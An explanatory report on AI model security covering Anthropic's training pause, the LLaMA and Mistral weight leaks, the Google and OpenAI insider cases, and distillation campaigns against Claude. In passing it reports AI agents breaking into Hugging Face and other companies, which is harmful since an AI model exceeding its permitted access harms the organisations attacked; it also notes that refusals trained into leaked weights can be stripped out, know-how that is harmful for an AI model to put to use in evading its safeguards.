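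OpenAI wants developers to agree on these standards among themselves, while Amodei wants a law. OpenAI's statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. But it gives a good reason for shared standards, which is that a developer that slows down alone can't tell whether its rivals have done the same. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity figures, although they are commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't verify figures produced by the company's internal code, however, so rivals would still have to trust them.

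### The price of six weeks

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, or 13 weeks, a six-week delay would use up 46% of that lead. The same delay would use up 23% of a six-month lead over a Chinese company, or 12% of a twelve-month lead.

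These figures overstate the loss because they are based on the assumption that Anthropic stands still while everyone else advances. Smaller research runs continued during the delay, and if they produce better training methods or data, Anthropic may recover some of the lost time in January. The delay in pretraining also doesn't reduce sales until the new model would have been ready, so the earlier calculation of lost revenue applies only from that date.

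The pause on general releases reduces sales now and has no fixed end. It received less attention than the training delay but could cost more, depending on how much the new models would have added to what customers already spend on the old ones.

Nothing required Anthropic's rivals to slow down with it. OpenAI had lost time to its own pause in September, so Anthropic probably gave up less ground to OpenAI than the calculation suggests. Google was still moving quickly. Constantin reports that, the day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent leap to self-improvement, the kind of progress Amodei wants to slow.

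Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement to close at $106.45, according to WPXI, though this was still below their opening price of $111.50 on 19 November. Investors may have thought a safer model would be worth more than an earlier one, or that the delay made a serious accident less likely.

Other explanations for the rise in Anthropic's shares are at least as plausible. Anthropic had told investors in October that it had put off training a powerful model over security concerns, so they may already have known about the delay. The essay also mentioned that Claude was helping the company replace outside software. Mynavi News reports that this passage drew attention and that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day. Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because they saw Claude as a threat to those companies. The rise is a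 counterexample to the claim that shareholders will not tolerate any delay, but one day's trading can't show how they would react to six months without a new model.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models. If so, it might have planned to spend the next weeks on later training stages anyway, and the pause would barely affect its work. Another commenter replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose such a deception. The embedded evaluators could also check, if they can see the original training schedule and how Anthropic uses its chips. The staff transfers are harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle.

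Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay. This would make the delay better evidence of voluntary caution than OpenAI's pauses, which followed visible failures. But Anthropic had reasons to show restraint whether or not its leaders were sincere. Its models had broken into three organisations earlier in the year, and Congress was about to change hands after an election in which, Johnson writes, many voters had turned against AI.

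Anthropic's large cash reserve also made it easier to wait. The company has promised to wait longer if security is still not good enough in January, and by then it will have lost more of its lead over Google.

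## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the record of lost weights since

A developer can later release a model it has held back, but it cannot recover weights that have spread. In the best-known case, someone published the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers. Ten months later, a customer's employee leaked a model belonging to the French company Mistral. Neither leak appears to have involved a break-in at the developer.

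### How Meta shared the weights

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced the model on 24 February in four sizes, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At the time, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept their newest models on their own servers. Meta offered the model files to researchers so that those without large data centres could study how such models work and why they produce biased or false statements. Researchers from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply. Meta decided each application separately, and its licence allowed only noncommercial research.

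On 3 March a torrent of the model, which let people download it in pieces from one another, appeared on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the company's way of sharing models. That statement does not establish whether the leaker was an approved researcher or had got around the approval process.

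Meta's plan depended on every recipient keeping to the licence. If each recipient independently had a 0.1% chance of passing the files on, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2% with 20 recipients (1 − 0.999²⁰) and about 63% with 1,000. Better vetting makes each recipient less likely to leak the files, but a developer that wants to help a whole research community still has to trust a lot of people.

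### Why Meta could not recall LLaMA

Meta asked websites to remove the model. In a request to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Meta claimed that a user's copy infringed its copyright. The user's page went offline. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned people not to upload the weights.

Takedown requests work on companies that run websites and have to obey the law. They can't remove copies from private disks, and a torrent has no central server to shut down. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advisers from more than 30 countries, concludes that removing a model from the main hosting sites deters many casual users. Determined users can still find a copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere.

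A partial clean-up achieves little because the remaining copies can keep spreading. If everyone with a copy gives it to one new person each day, one copy becomes 1,024 in ten days. If the developer then destroys 99% of them, about ten remain, and a week later there are more than 1,000 again. Real copying slows down once most interested people have the file, but by then there are many more copies to find.

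The developer also loses the ability to correct the model. A company can fix a fault in a hosted model for every user at once, but people who hold their own copies can ignore the update.

Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to copies of the weights held elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that a determined holder can also remove any refusals trained into the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can weaken a model's safety training by accident when they adapt it. They also doubt that licences help much, citing allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's later models although the licence prohibited it.

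Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives more lasting protection, because a thief can't extract material the model was never trained on. According to research cited by Bengio and colleagues, this can be ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added after training. But it may remove useful abilities, which makes it a poor fit for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which was useful to defenders because it could find software flaws.

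### What people built from LLaMA

Anyone with the weights could improve LLaMA using far less computing than it took to train. In *LLaMA*, the paper that introduced the model, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report that the largest version took about 21 days to train on 2,048 chips. Brief further training on instructions then raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 63.4% to 68.9%. They estimate that developing all four models used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity. The final training runs used 777 of those, or 29%, and people who downloaded the weights also benefited from the development work that used the rest.

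Stanford researchers soon used LLaMA to make a chatbot called Alpaca. An encyclopedia article copied on iiab.live describes it as comparable to one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models and built at modest cost. By 19 April, less than seven weeks after the leak, Willison (2023) was trying out LLaVA, which combined a LLaMA derivative called Vicuna with a vision model to handle images as well as text.

These projects are weaker evidence for the leak's benefits than they seem. Meta had intended the model for university researchers, who could have done much of this work with approved copies. The leak mainly gave access to people whom Meta would have turned down or who never applied, such as hobbyists.

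Open weights have also helped defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack with a commercial frontier model, but the model's safeguards blocked its questions because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports that Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to study a log of more than 17,000 events. Running the model on its own servers also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Zhipu had released GLM 5.2 deliberately, so the example supports open release rather than leaks.

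### The senators' letter and Llama 2

The early misuse of LLaMA was mostly minor. A US Senate (2023) letter of 6 June to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned people who used the model to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. It also noted that Stanford had taken Alpaca offline after the chatbot gave false and troubling answers. The senators who wrote the letter, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, led the subcommittee responsible for technology and privacy. They expected spammers and cybercriminals to adopt LLaMA but gave no example of one who had.

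Özcan and colleagues wrote two years later that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against treating this as proof of safety, because the models were improving quickly. Misuse is also hard to count when people run a model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they ask.

The senators objected mainly to Meta's lack of foresight. They put "leak" in quotation marks and wrote that Meta "should have known" the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to assess the risk, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers instead. They wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA complied. But they accepted that open access helps researchers find and fix faults and keeps a few companies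 from dominating AI.

The criticism of Meta's testing seems fair. Touvron and colleagues checked LLaMA for toxic language with about 100,000 prompts and measured its bias and truthfulness, but their paper doesn't cover what criminals might do with the weights. Hosting the model on Meta's servers would have prevented this kind of leak, but it would also have restricted research that examines or changes the weights, which was a major reason for sharing them.

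Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

The leak may have made that decision easier. A comparable model was already in circulation, so releasing Llama 2 added less risk than it otherwise would have. Bengio and colleagues warn that such marginal risks can add up over successive releases, as they could under the exception in OpenAI's framework. Meta also had other reasons to release the model. It had already promised larger models in the LLaMA paper, and the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to its commercial success. Meta wasn't selling access to LLaMA, so it lost no subscriptions when the model leaked. Anthropic and OpenAI do sell access,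 so they have much more to lose from a leak.

### The Mistral leak of January 2024

The next model to leak was one Mistral had built from Llama 2. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the weights on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Some people suspected it came from Mistral, partly because it used the same prompt format as the company's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed this and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

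Mensch said the copy was quantised and watermarked. Quantising a model means storing its weights as shorter numbers, which loses some accuracy but lets the model run on weaker computers. It also makes the model easier to move, since 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each but only 35 gigabytes at half a byte each. A watermark is a hidden mark that can help a developer work out whose copy leaked, but it doesn't prevent anyone from copying the file.

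Mistral took the loss more lightly than Meta had. Mensch didn't ask for the model's removal, and joked that the person who posted it "might consider attribution". According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the model matched or beat Mistral's best open-weight model in most early tests, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. But Mistral had less to lose because it had finished pretraining the model months earlier and had made progress since.

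Mistral's customer and Meta's researchers had received the weights themselves, so neither company could cut off access as Anthropic later did with Mythos Preview.

### The public record of stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Neither the two leaks nor the AI-related breaches below, which became public in 2026, are confirmed thefts of weights.

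| Incident | What outsiders obtained | Did weights get out? |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, March 2023 | The model files | Yes, in a leak |
| Mistral, January 2024 | A quantised copy of an older model | Yes, in a leak |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the hosted model for about two weeks | No, according to Anthropic |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal datasets and credentials | No confirmed theft |
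| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Billing records, credentials, datasets and other AI-related data | Unclear |

The last case shows how hard such reports can be to interpret. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two attacks on Fireworks, which supplies AI systems to more than 10,000 customers. One attack reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider. The hackers took "datasets and other AI-related data", which may or may not include weights.

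The lack of confirmed thefts would be reassuring if thefts usually became public. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights, and that the public would hear about one theft in ten. Hearing of none should lower the estimate only slightly, to

*0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) = 18%*

If the public would hear about nine thefts in ten, the same silence should lower it to about 2%.

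Whether a theft becomes public depends largely on what the thief does with the model. Posting the weights online reveals the theft, and a company selling access to a stolen model risks having users recognise it, as some did with Mistral's. The lack of public reports of stolen frontier models is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen one and published it. A government that uses a stolen model in secret runs much less risk of exposure.

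The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that the defences work. A company may not know that its weights were stolen, just as Anthropic didn't notice the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview until it received a tip. A company that does know may keep quiet to protect its customers' trust or its share price. Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies only after a newspaper asked. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

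### How LLaMA differs from today's closed models

LLaMA was easier to leak than a closed model is now, because Meta had given the weights to people outside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI don't send outside researchers the weights of their best models. To get those weights, an outsider would have to break into a protected system or get help from someone with access, while LLaMA's leaker may have just shared a copy that Meta had supplied.

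It was also less capable than the best models of its time. On MMLU, the largest LLaMA scored 63.4%, compared with 69.3% for Google's PaLM, which was a year old. OpenAI announced GPT-4 eleven days after the leak, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for GPT-3.5. The leak therefore gave criminals a model that was less restricted than ChatGPT but no more capable.

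LLaMA lacked most of the abilities that make today's models dangerous. Its largest version solved only 23.7% of the problems in a test of short programming tasks on the first attempt, whereas Mythos Preview can find flaws in operating systems. The mild consequences of the LLaMA leak are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a model like Mythos Preview leaked.

However, fewer people could run a stolen frontier model than could run LLaMA. LLaMA's 13-billion-weight version worked on a single chip, so hobbyists could use it at home. Today's largest models need far more hardware. Training Grok 4 took nearly 700 times as much electricity as training the largest LLaMA, according to estimates by Epoch AI and Meta, although the difference in running costs is probably smaller. A government or large company could obtain the necessary chips, and some criminals could rent them or use stolen accounts.

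*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stealing a model's weights could erase years of a country's technological advantage, but that estimate looks too high while open-weight models trail the best closed ones so closely.

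## Theft by insiders: the Google and OpenAI prosecutions

Employees work every day with designs and methods that can help a rival build its own models, whereas stolen weights give a thief only one finished model. Neither the Google nor the OpenAI prosecution concerns model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing plans for the supercomputers on which Google trains its models. In October prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with secretly recording conversations at the company, which he denies.

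### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which summarises the 2024 indictment, his uploads to a personal Google Cloud account began on 21 May 2022 and ended on 2 May 2023. Ding copied material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors said this got past Google's data loss prevention system, which is meant to catch confidential files leaving the network.

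The number of files prosecutors said were taken rose from over 500 in 2024 to over 1,000 a year later, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*. At trial, prosecutors described the material as more than 2,000 pages.

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* outlines the seven categories of trade secrets in the case. They covered the chips Google designs for AI, its systems built from graphics chips, a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the software that lets thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

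### Two Chinese companies

About three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Software engineer charged in AI tech theft* (2024) gives the salary as about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent nearly five months in China from late October 2022, meeting investors for the company. By the end of May 2023 he was also running his own start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors say he did not tell Google about either company.

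That November he presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. In a company document he claimed experience with Google's platform of ten thousand processors and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While he was away, an intern scanned his badge at Google so that he appeared to be there, according to Mint.

Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned on the 26th. ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* reports that Google officials learned three days later that he had appeared in Beijing as a chief executive. Google learned this 19 months after the first upload. The Justice Department's summaries don't mention anyone at Google raising an alarm during the year he was copying.

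### How designs save money

A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Chips sit idle when data arrives late or when one failed machine holds up the rest. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 30% of the time, and a better network and better software would raise that to 45%. The same training would then need only two-thirds of the chip time (30/45), which would save about $167 million on a $500 million run, and the company would save again on the next run.

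Documents like Google's also show which designs failed or were not worth trying. But a rival still needs chips, which American export controls restrict, and details of Google's own processors are less useful to someone who can't manufacture them. Ding's lawyers told the court that his company, Zhisuan, is defunct, so it seems to have gained little from the files.

### The judge's ruling on espionage

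American law punishes theft of trade secrets with up to 10 years in prison per count, and economic espionage with up to 15. To prove espionage, prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, this is the whole difference between the two sets of charges. Ding argued before the trial that he couldn't be guilty of espionage because no government had sponsored him. Judge Vince Chhabria answered that the law doesn't require sponsorship, according to Courthouse News.

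The jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On 20 August Judge Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage counts and upheld the theft convictions. As quoted by Mint, Chhabria found insufficient evidence that Ding "knew or intended during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe" that China's government would benefit.

The timing probably hurt the prosecution, because Ding applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai in late 2023, months after the uploads ended. He promised in the application to help China catch up in computing infrastructure, but someone who steals files to start a company may look for government support later. Prosecutors also presented evidence that Ding meant to assist two state-controlled entities, but Chhabria did not find the case as a whole strong enough. Atkins (2026) reports that Chhabria described the theft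 as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

The ruling does not settle Ding's motive, because a judge can doubt the proof of a motive without believing there was none. The Justice Department is appealing the ruling (KSAT, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his theft conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

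On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. NDTV Profit reports that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for the offence. This time he called the theft "systematic" and "brazen". That is consistent with his August description only if Ding copied the files methodically but had no good plan for using them.

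### The recorder at OpenAI

The defendant in the OpenAI case, Abdulrahman Alfozan, is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who joined the company's product team in July 2025. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company's leaders met and briefed government officials there. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan planted the recorder and had used an AI chatbot to help program it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). He allegedly asked the chatbot for features including speech-triggered recording, a Wi-Fi connection and an encrypted memory card.

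On 5 October, staff allegedly found a second device in a bag the engineer had left unattended. The Justice Department arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, according to a court filing reported in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

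The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, William Pernik, told The National that the allegations seemed "wholly out of character" (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, 2026). He also stressed that prosecutors had not accused Alfozan of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government.

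Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail on 19 October, finding a "significant" risk that he would not return to court. Prosecutors had pointed to his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of OpenAI conversations recorded throughout September. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* adds that he allegedly transcribed recordings with AI, sorted them by date and subject, and uploaded some to Dropbox. His defence denies any "special or covert ties to the Saudi government".

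Prosecutors also acknowledged knowing of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, which could lead to further charges but has not so far.

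KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that in December the government asked a judge to return the defendant to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

### Methods are harder to confine than weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. A cheaper way to train a model would qualify, as would a recipe for mixing its training data. Most of what Ding took falls outside this definition because it concerned computing hardware, but documents about algorithmic insights can leave a company in the same ways.

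Such insights are worth a lot. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. A developer whose methods were a year out of date would therefore need about $1.4 billion of computing to match a rival's $500 million training run.

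A thief would usually save less than the $900 million difference, because that estimate covers progress across the whole field. Researchers publish many of their improvements, so a rival only needs to steal the ones that one company has kept secret.

An insight can also take up far less data than a model. An hour of conversation at 150 words a minute comes to about 9,000 words, or roughly 54 kilobytes of text. A 70-billion-weight model, at 140 gigabytes, is about 2.6 million times as large. A system that flags unusually large transfers would have little chance of detecting the transcript, and an employee who remembers the main idea doesn't need to transfer anything.

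A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers and control who reaches them, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways for these methods to get out. The experts they consulted considered the routes that involve people, such as a careless conversation or a recruited employee, highly feasible even for attackers with few resources. These are expert judgements, not counts of real thefts, but they fit the Google case, in which one engineer with a laptop got past the company's controls.

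### Protection and its cost to research

The RAND report sets out five security levels for insights, which build on RAND's separate levels for weights. A company may reasonably aim higher on one scale than on the other.

| Insight security level | Main protections | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and good industry practice | Small |
| 3 | Formal classification of data, insider-threat programmes, divided networks, checks on suppliers | Substantial, but probably workable in an ordinary company |
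| 4 and 5 | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication | A different way of working, possibly with government help |

The main principle is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the information their own work requires. Suppose a company splits 100 researchers who all share their results into five closed groups of 20. One disloyal researcher can then reveal only about a fifth of the work. But the number of pairs of colleagues who can compare notes falls by 81%, from 4,950 to 950, and some of the lost conversations would have solved a problem or exposed a mistake.

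Insider-threat programmes, which look for suspicious behaviour among staff, have a different drawback. In a hypothetical company of 5,000 people, five of them thieves, a monitoring system that flags 80% of thieves and 1% of everyone else would flag four thieves and about 50 innocent people. Investigators would have to clear more than 90% of the people they looked into, some of whom might resent being investigated enough to leave.

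Strict secrecy would also affect researchers outside the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count conference talks and casual conversations among the major risks, but researchers elsewhere learn about new methods and find faults in them through these exchanges. A developer can publish its safety research and keep its training methods secret, but the two overlap when a model's safety depends on how it was trained.

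### How the companies found out

Ding drew attention to himself by appearing at a public event as the head of a competing company. At OpenAI, security staff found an object in a room. OpenAI acted quickly, and an arrest followed nine days later, but if prosecutors are right about the recordings, someone had been collecting conversations there for weeks. A more careful insider would avoid public appearances and leave nothing for security staff to find, so the cases that reach court probably underrepresent thieves who quietly pass secrets to a buyer.

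Comparing badge records with laptop connection records might have exposed Ding earlier. If a badge is used in California while its owner's laptop connects from China, the combination is suspicious even if neither record is suspicious alone. Limiting access to files would have helped less, because his job gave him legitimate access to confidential information about both the hardware and the software. The complaint against Alfozan, by contrast, alleges that he had no authority to enter the conference room.

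A foreign motive is hard to prove, but that matters more to a court than to a security team. An engineer stealing for his own start-up may copy the same files as one stealing for a government, and the start-up can pass them to the government later. A company that waited for proof that a foreign government directed the theft would act too late.

A company would also be wrong to treat nationality as evidence of guilt. Doing so could drive away foreign researchers who have done nothing wrong, and it would miss an American thief. In Ding's case, Pernik objected that his client's birthplace had received the most attention, and in 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

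### Would Ding's punishment deter others?

Ding's fine and restitution total about $214,000, or 14 months of the salary Rongshu offered him. That is little compared with what a successful AI company could be worth. His lawyers argued that he had already lost far more, since no technology company will trust him again and the United States may deport him. Those losses are heavy for someone who wants to stay in the American industry, but they would matter much less to someone planning to leave the country with the files.

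The sentence also came more than four years after the first upload, long enough for a competitor to have built and replaced a data centre using the designs. A prison term can discourage future thefts, but it can't remove the knowledge people have already gained from the stolen files.

The United States can use sanctions against people its courts cannot reach. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the Chinese start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. It used a 2023 law against trade-secret theft that it had first applied in February, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected and threatened unspecified countermeasures.

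The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan and says it had no warning. Zhisuan had already failed, so the sanctions mainly hurt MiraclePlus, the incubator, which risks having its American assets frozen and its banking restricted. The sanctions also give other investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from.

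## Copying a model through its public service: the distillation campaigns

Linwei Ding needed a job at Google to copy its designs, but copying a model's abilities requires only a customer account, because the model's answers can be used to train another model. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese companies of collecting millions of such answers. This technique, called distillation, is also routine in AI development, which is one reason people disagree about whether the companies did anything unusual.

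### How distillation works

A developer sends the stronger model a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems, and records the answers. It throws out the bad ones, for instance by running each program to see if it works, then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers word by word. That model has normally been pretrained already, so distillation mostly replaces work in the later stages of training.

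Call the prompt *x* and the words of the recorded answer *y₁* to *yₙ*. The new model gives each recorded word a probability *p*, based on the prompt and the words before it. Training adjusts the new model's weights to reduce

*L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]*

A term is zero if the new model gave the recorded word a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability falls. If the model gives the two words of an answer probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, *L* is 0.69 + 1.39, or 2.08. Raising both probabilities to 0.9 lowers *L* to 0.21. Pretraining uses the same formula on text written mostly by people.

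A company that distils its own model can learn more from each answer. Before writing a word, a language model calculates a probability for every word it could write next. Suppose the stronger model would continue "The soup is" with "hot" 60% of the time, "cold" 30% and "salty" 10%. A recorded answer contains only one of these words. With access to all three probabilities, the company can train its new model to reduce

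*−[0.6 log p(hot) + 0.3 log p(cold) + 0.1 log p(salty)]*

which is lowest when the new model's probabilities are also 60%, 30% and 10%. Text alone leads to the same result on average, but slowly. Estimating the 30% with a typical error of five percentage points takes about 84 answers to the same prompt (0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05²). Public services normally return only text, or the probabilities of a few likely words, so an outsider needs far more answers than the model's owner would.

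The stronger model can also grade the new model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, using Claude to grade answers against set criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. A grade contains much less information than a full answer, but it lets the new model improve on its own attempts instead of only imitating another model's.

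### Why selling access exposes a model

A developer recovers the cost of training by selling the model's answers, and a customer who wants to copy the model pays the same price as anyone else. In the largest campaign that Anthropic has reported, the copier had 151 million exchanges with Claude. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens (the pieces of words by which developers charge) and cost $20 per million tokens, the bill would be about $6 million, little more than 1% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. The developer may not receive even that much, since Anthropic says that some of the accounts used stolen payment cards or credentials.

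Copying can also change how much a developer loses by delaying a release. The earlier formula for lost revenue assumed that a rival would launch on a fixed date. But a rival that depends on copying can't start until the model is on sale. If it then needs four months to copy the model, the developer has a four-month lead whether it releases in March or in May, and a delay only postpones the income. Few rivals depend on copying to that extent, so the loss from a real delay would fall between the two cases.

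Copiers target new models soon after release. Anthropic says that when it launched a new model while MiniMax was collecting answers from an older one, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Restricting a release to a few dozen vetted organisations makes copying harder, but the developer loses most of the sales.

### What the developers reported

OpenAI and Microsoft were already banning accounts they suspected of distillation in early 2025, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. A year later, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, Just Security reports.

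On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. In its September threat report, Anthropic described later and mostly larger campaigns by several companies, including Alibaba, Xiaomi and Zhipu, which is called Z.ai abroad.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
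|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, more than five times the entire total Anthropic had reported for it in February. Some of that increase may come from better detection.

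Anthropic's evidence for who was behind the accounts is fairly specific. The company says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that company's published product plans. In some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own services. But outsiders can't check the attribution, because Anthropic holds most of the records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it cites the campaigns in support of the chip export controls it has long favoured.

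The September counts also include a lot of traffic that wasn't simple copying. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help design its training systems, which speeds up research as any good programming assistant would.

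The forwarded requests carried customers' data to an American company, apparently without the customers' knowledge. One person, whom Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, asked Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of a single individual from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and the request reached Claude.

### The government's accusations

In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that foreign companies were using these campaigns to release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. That denial came months before the more detailed accusations of September.

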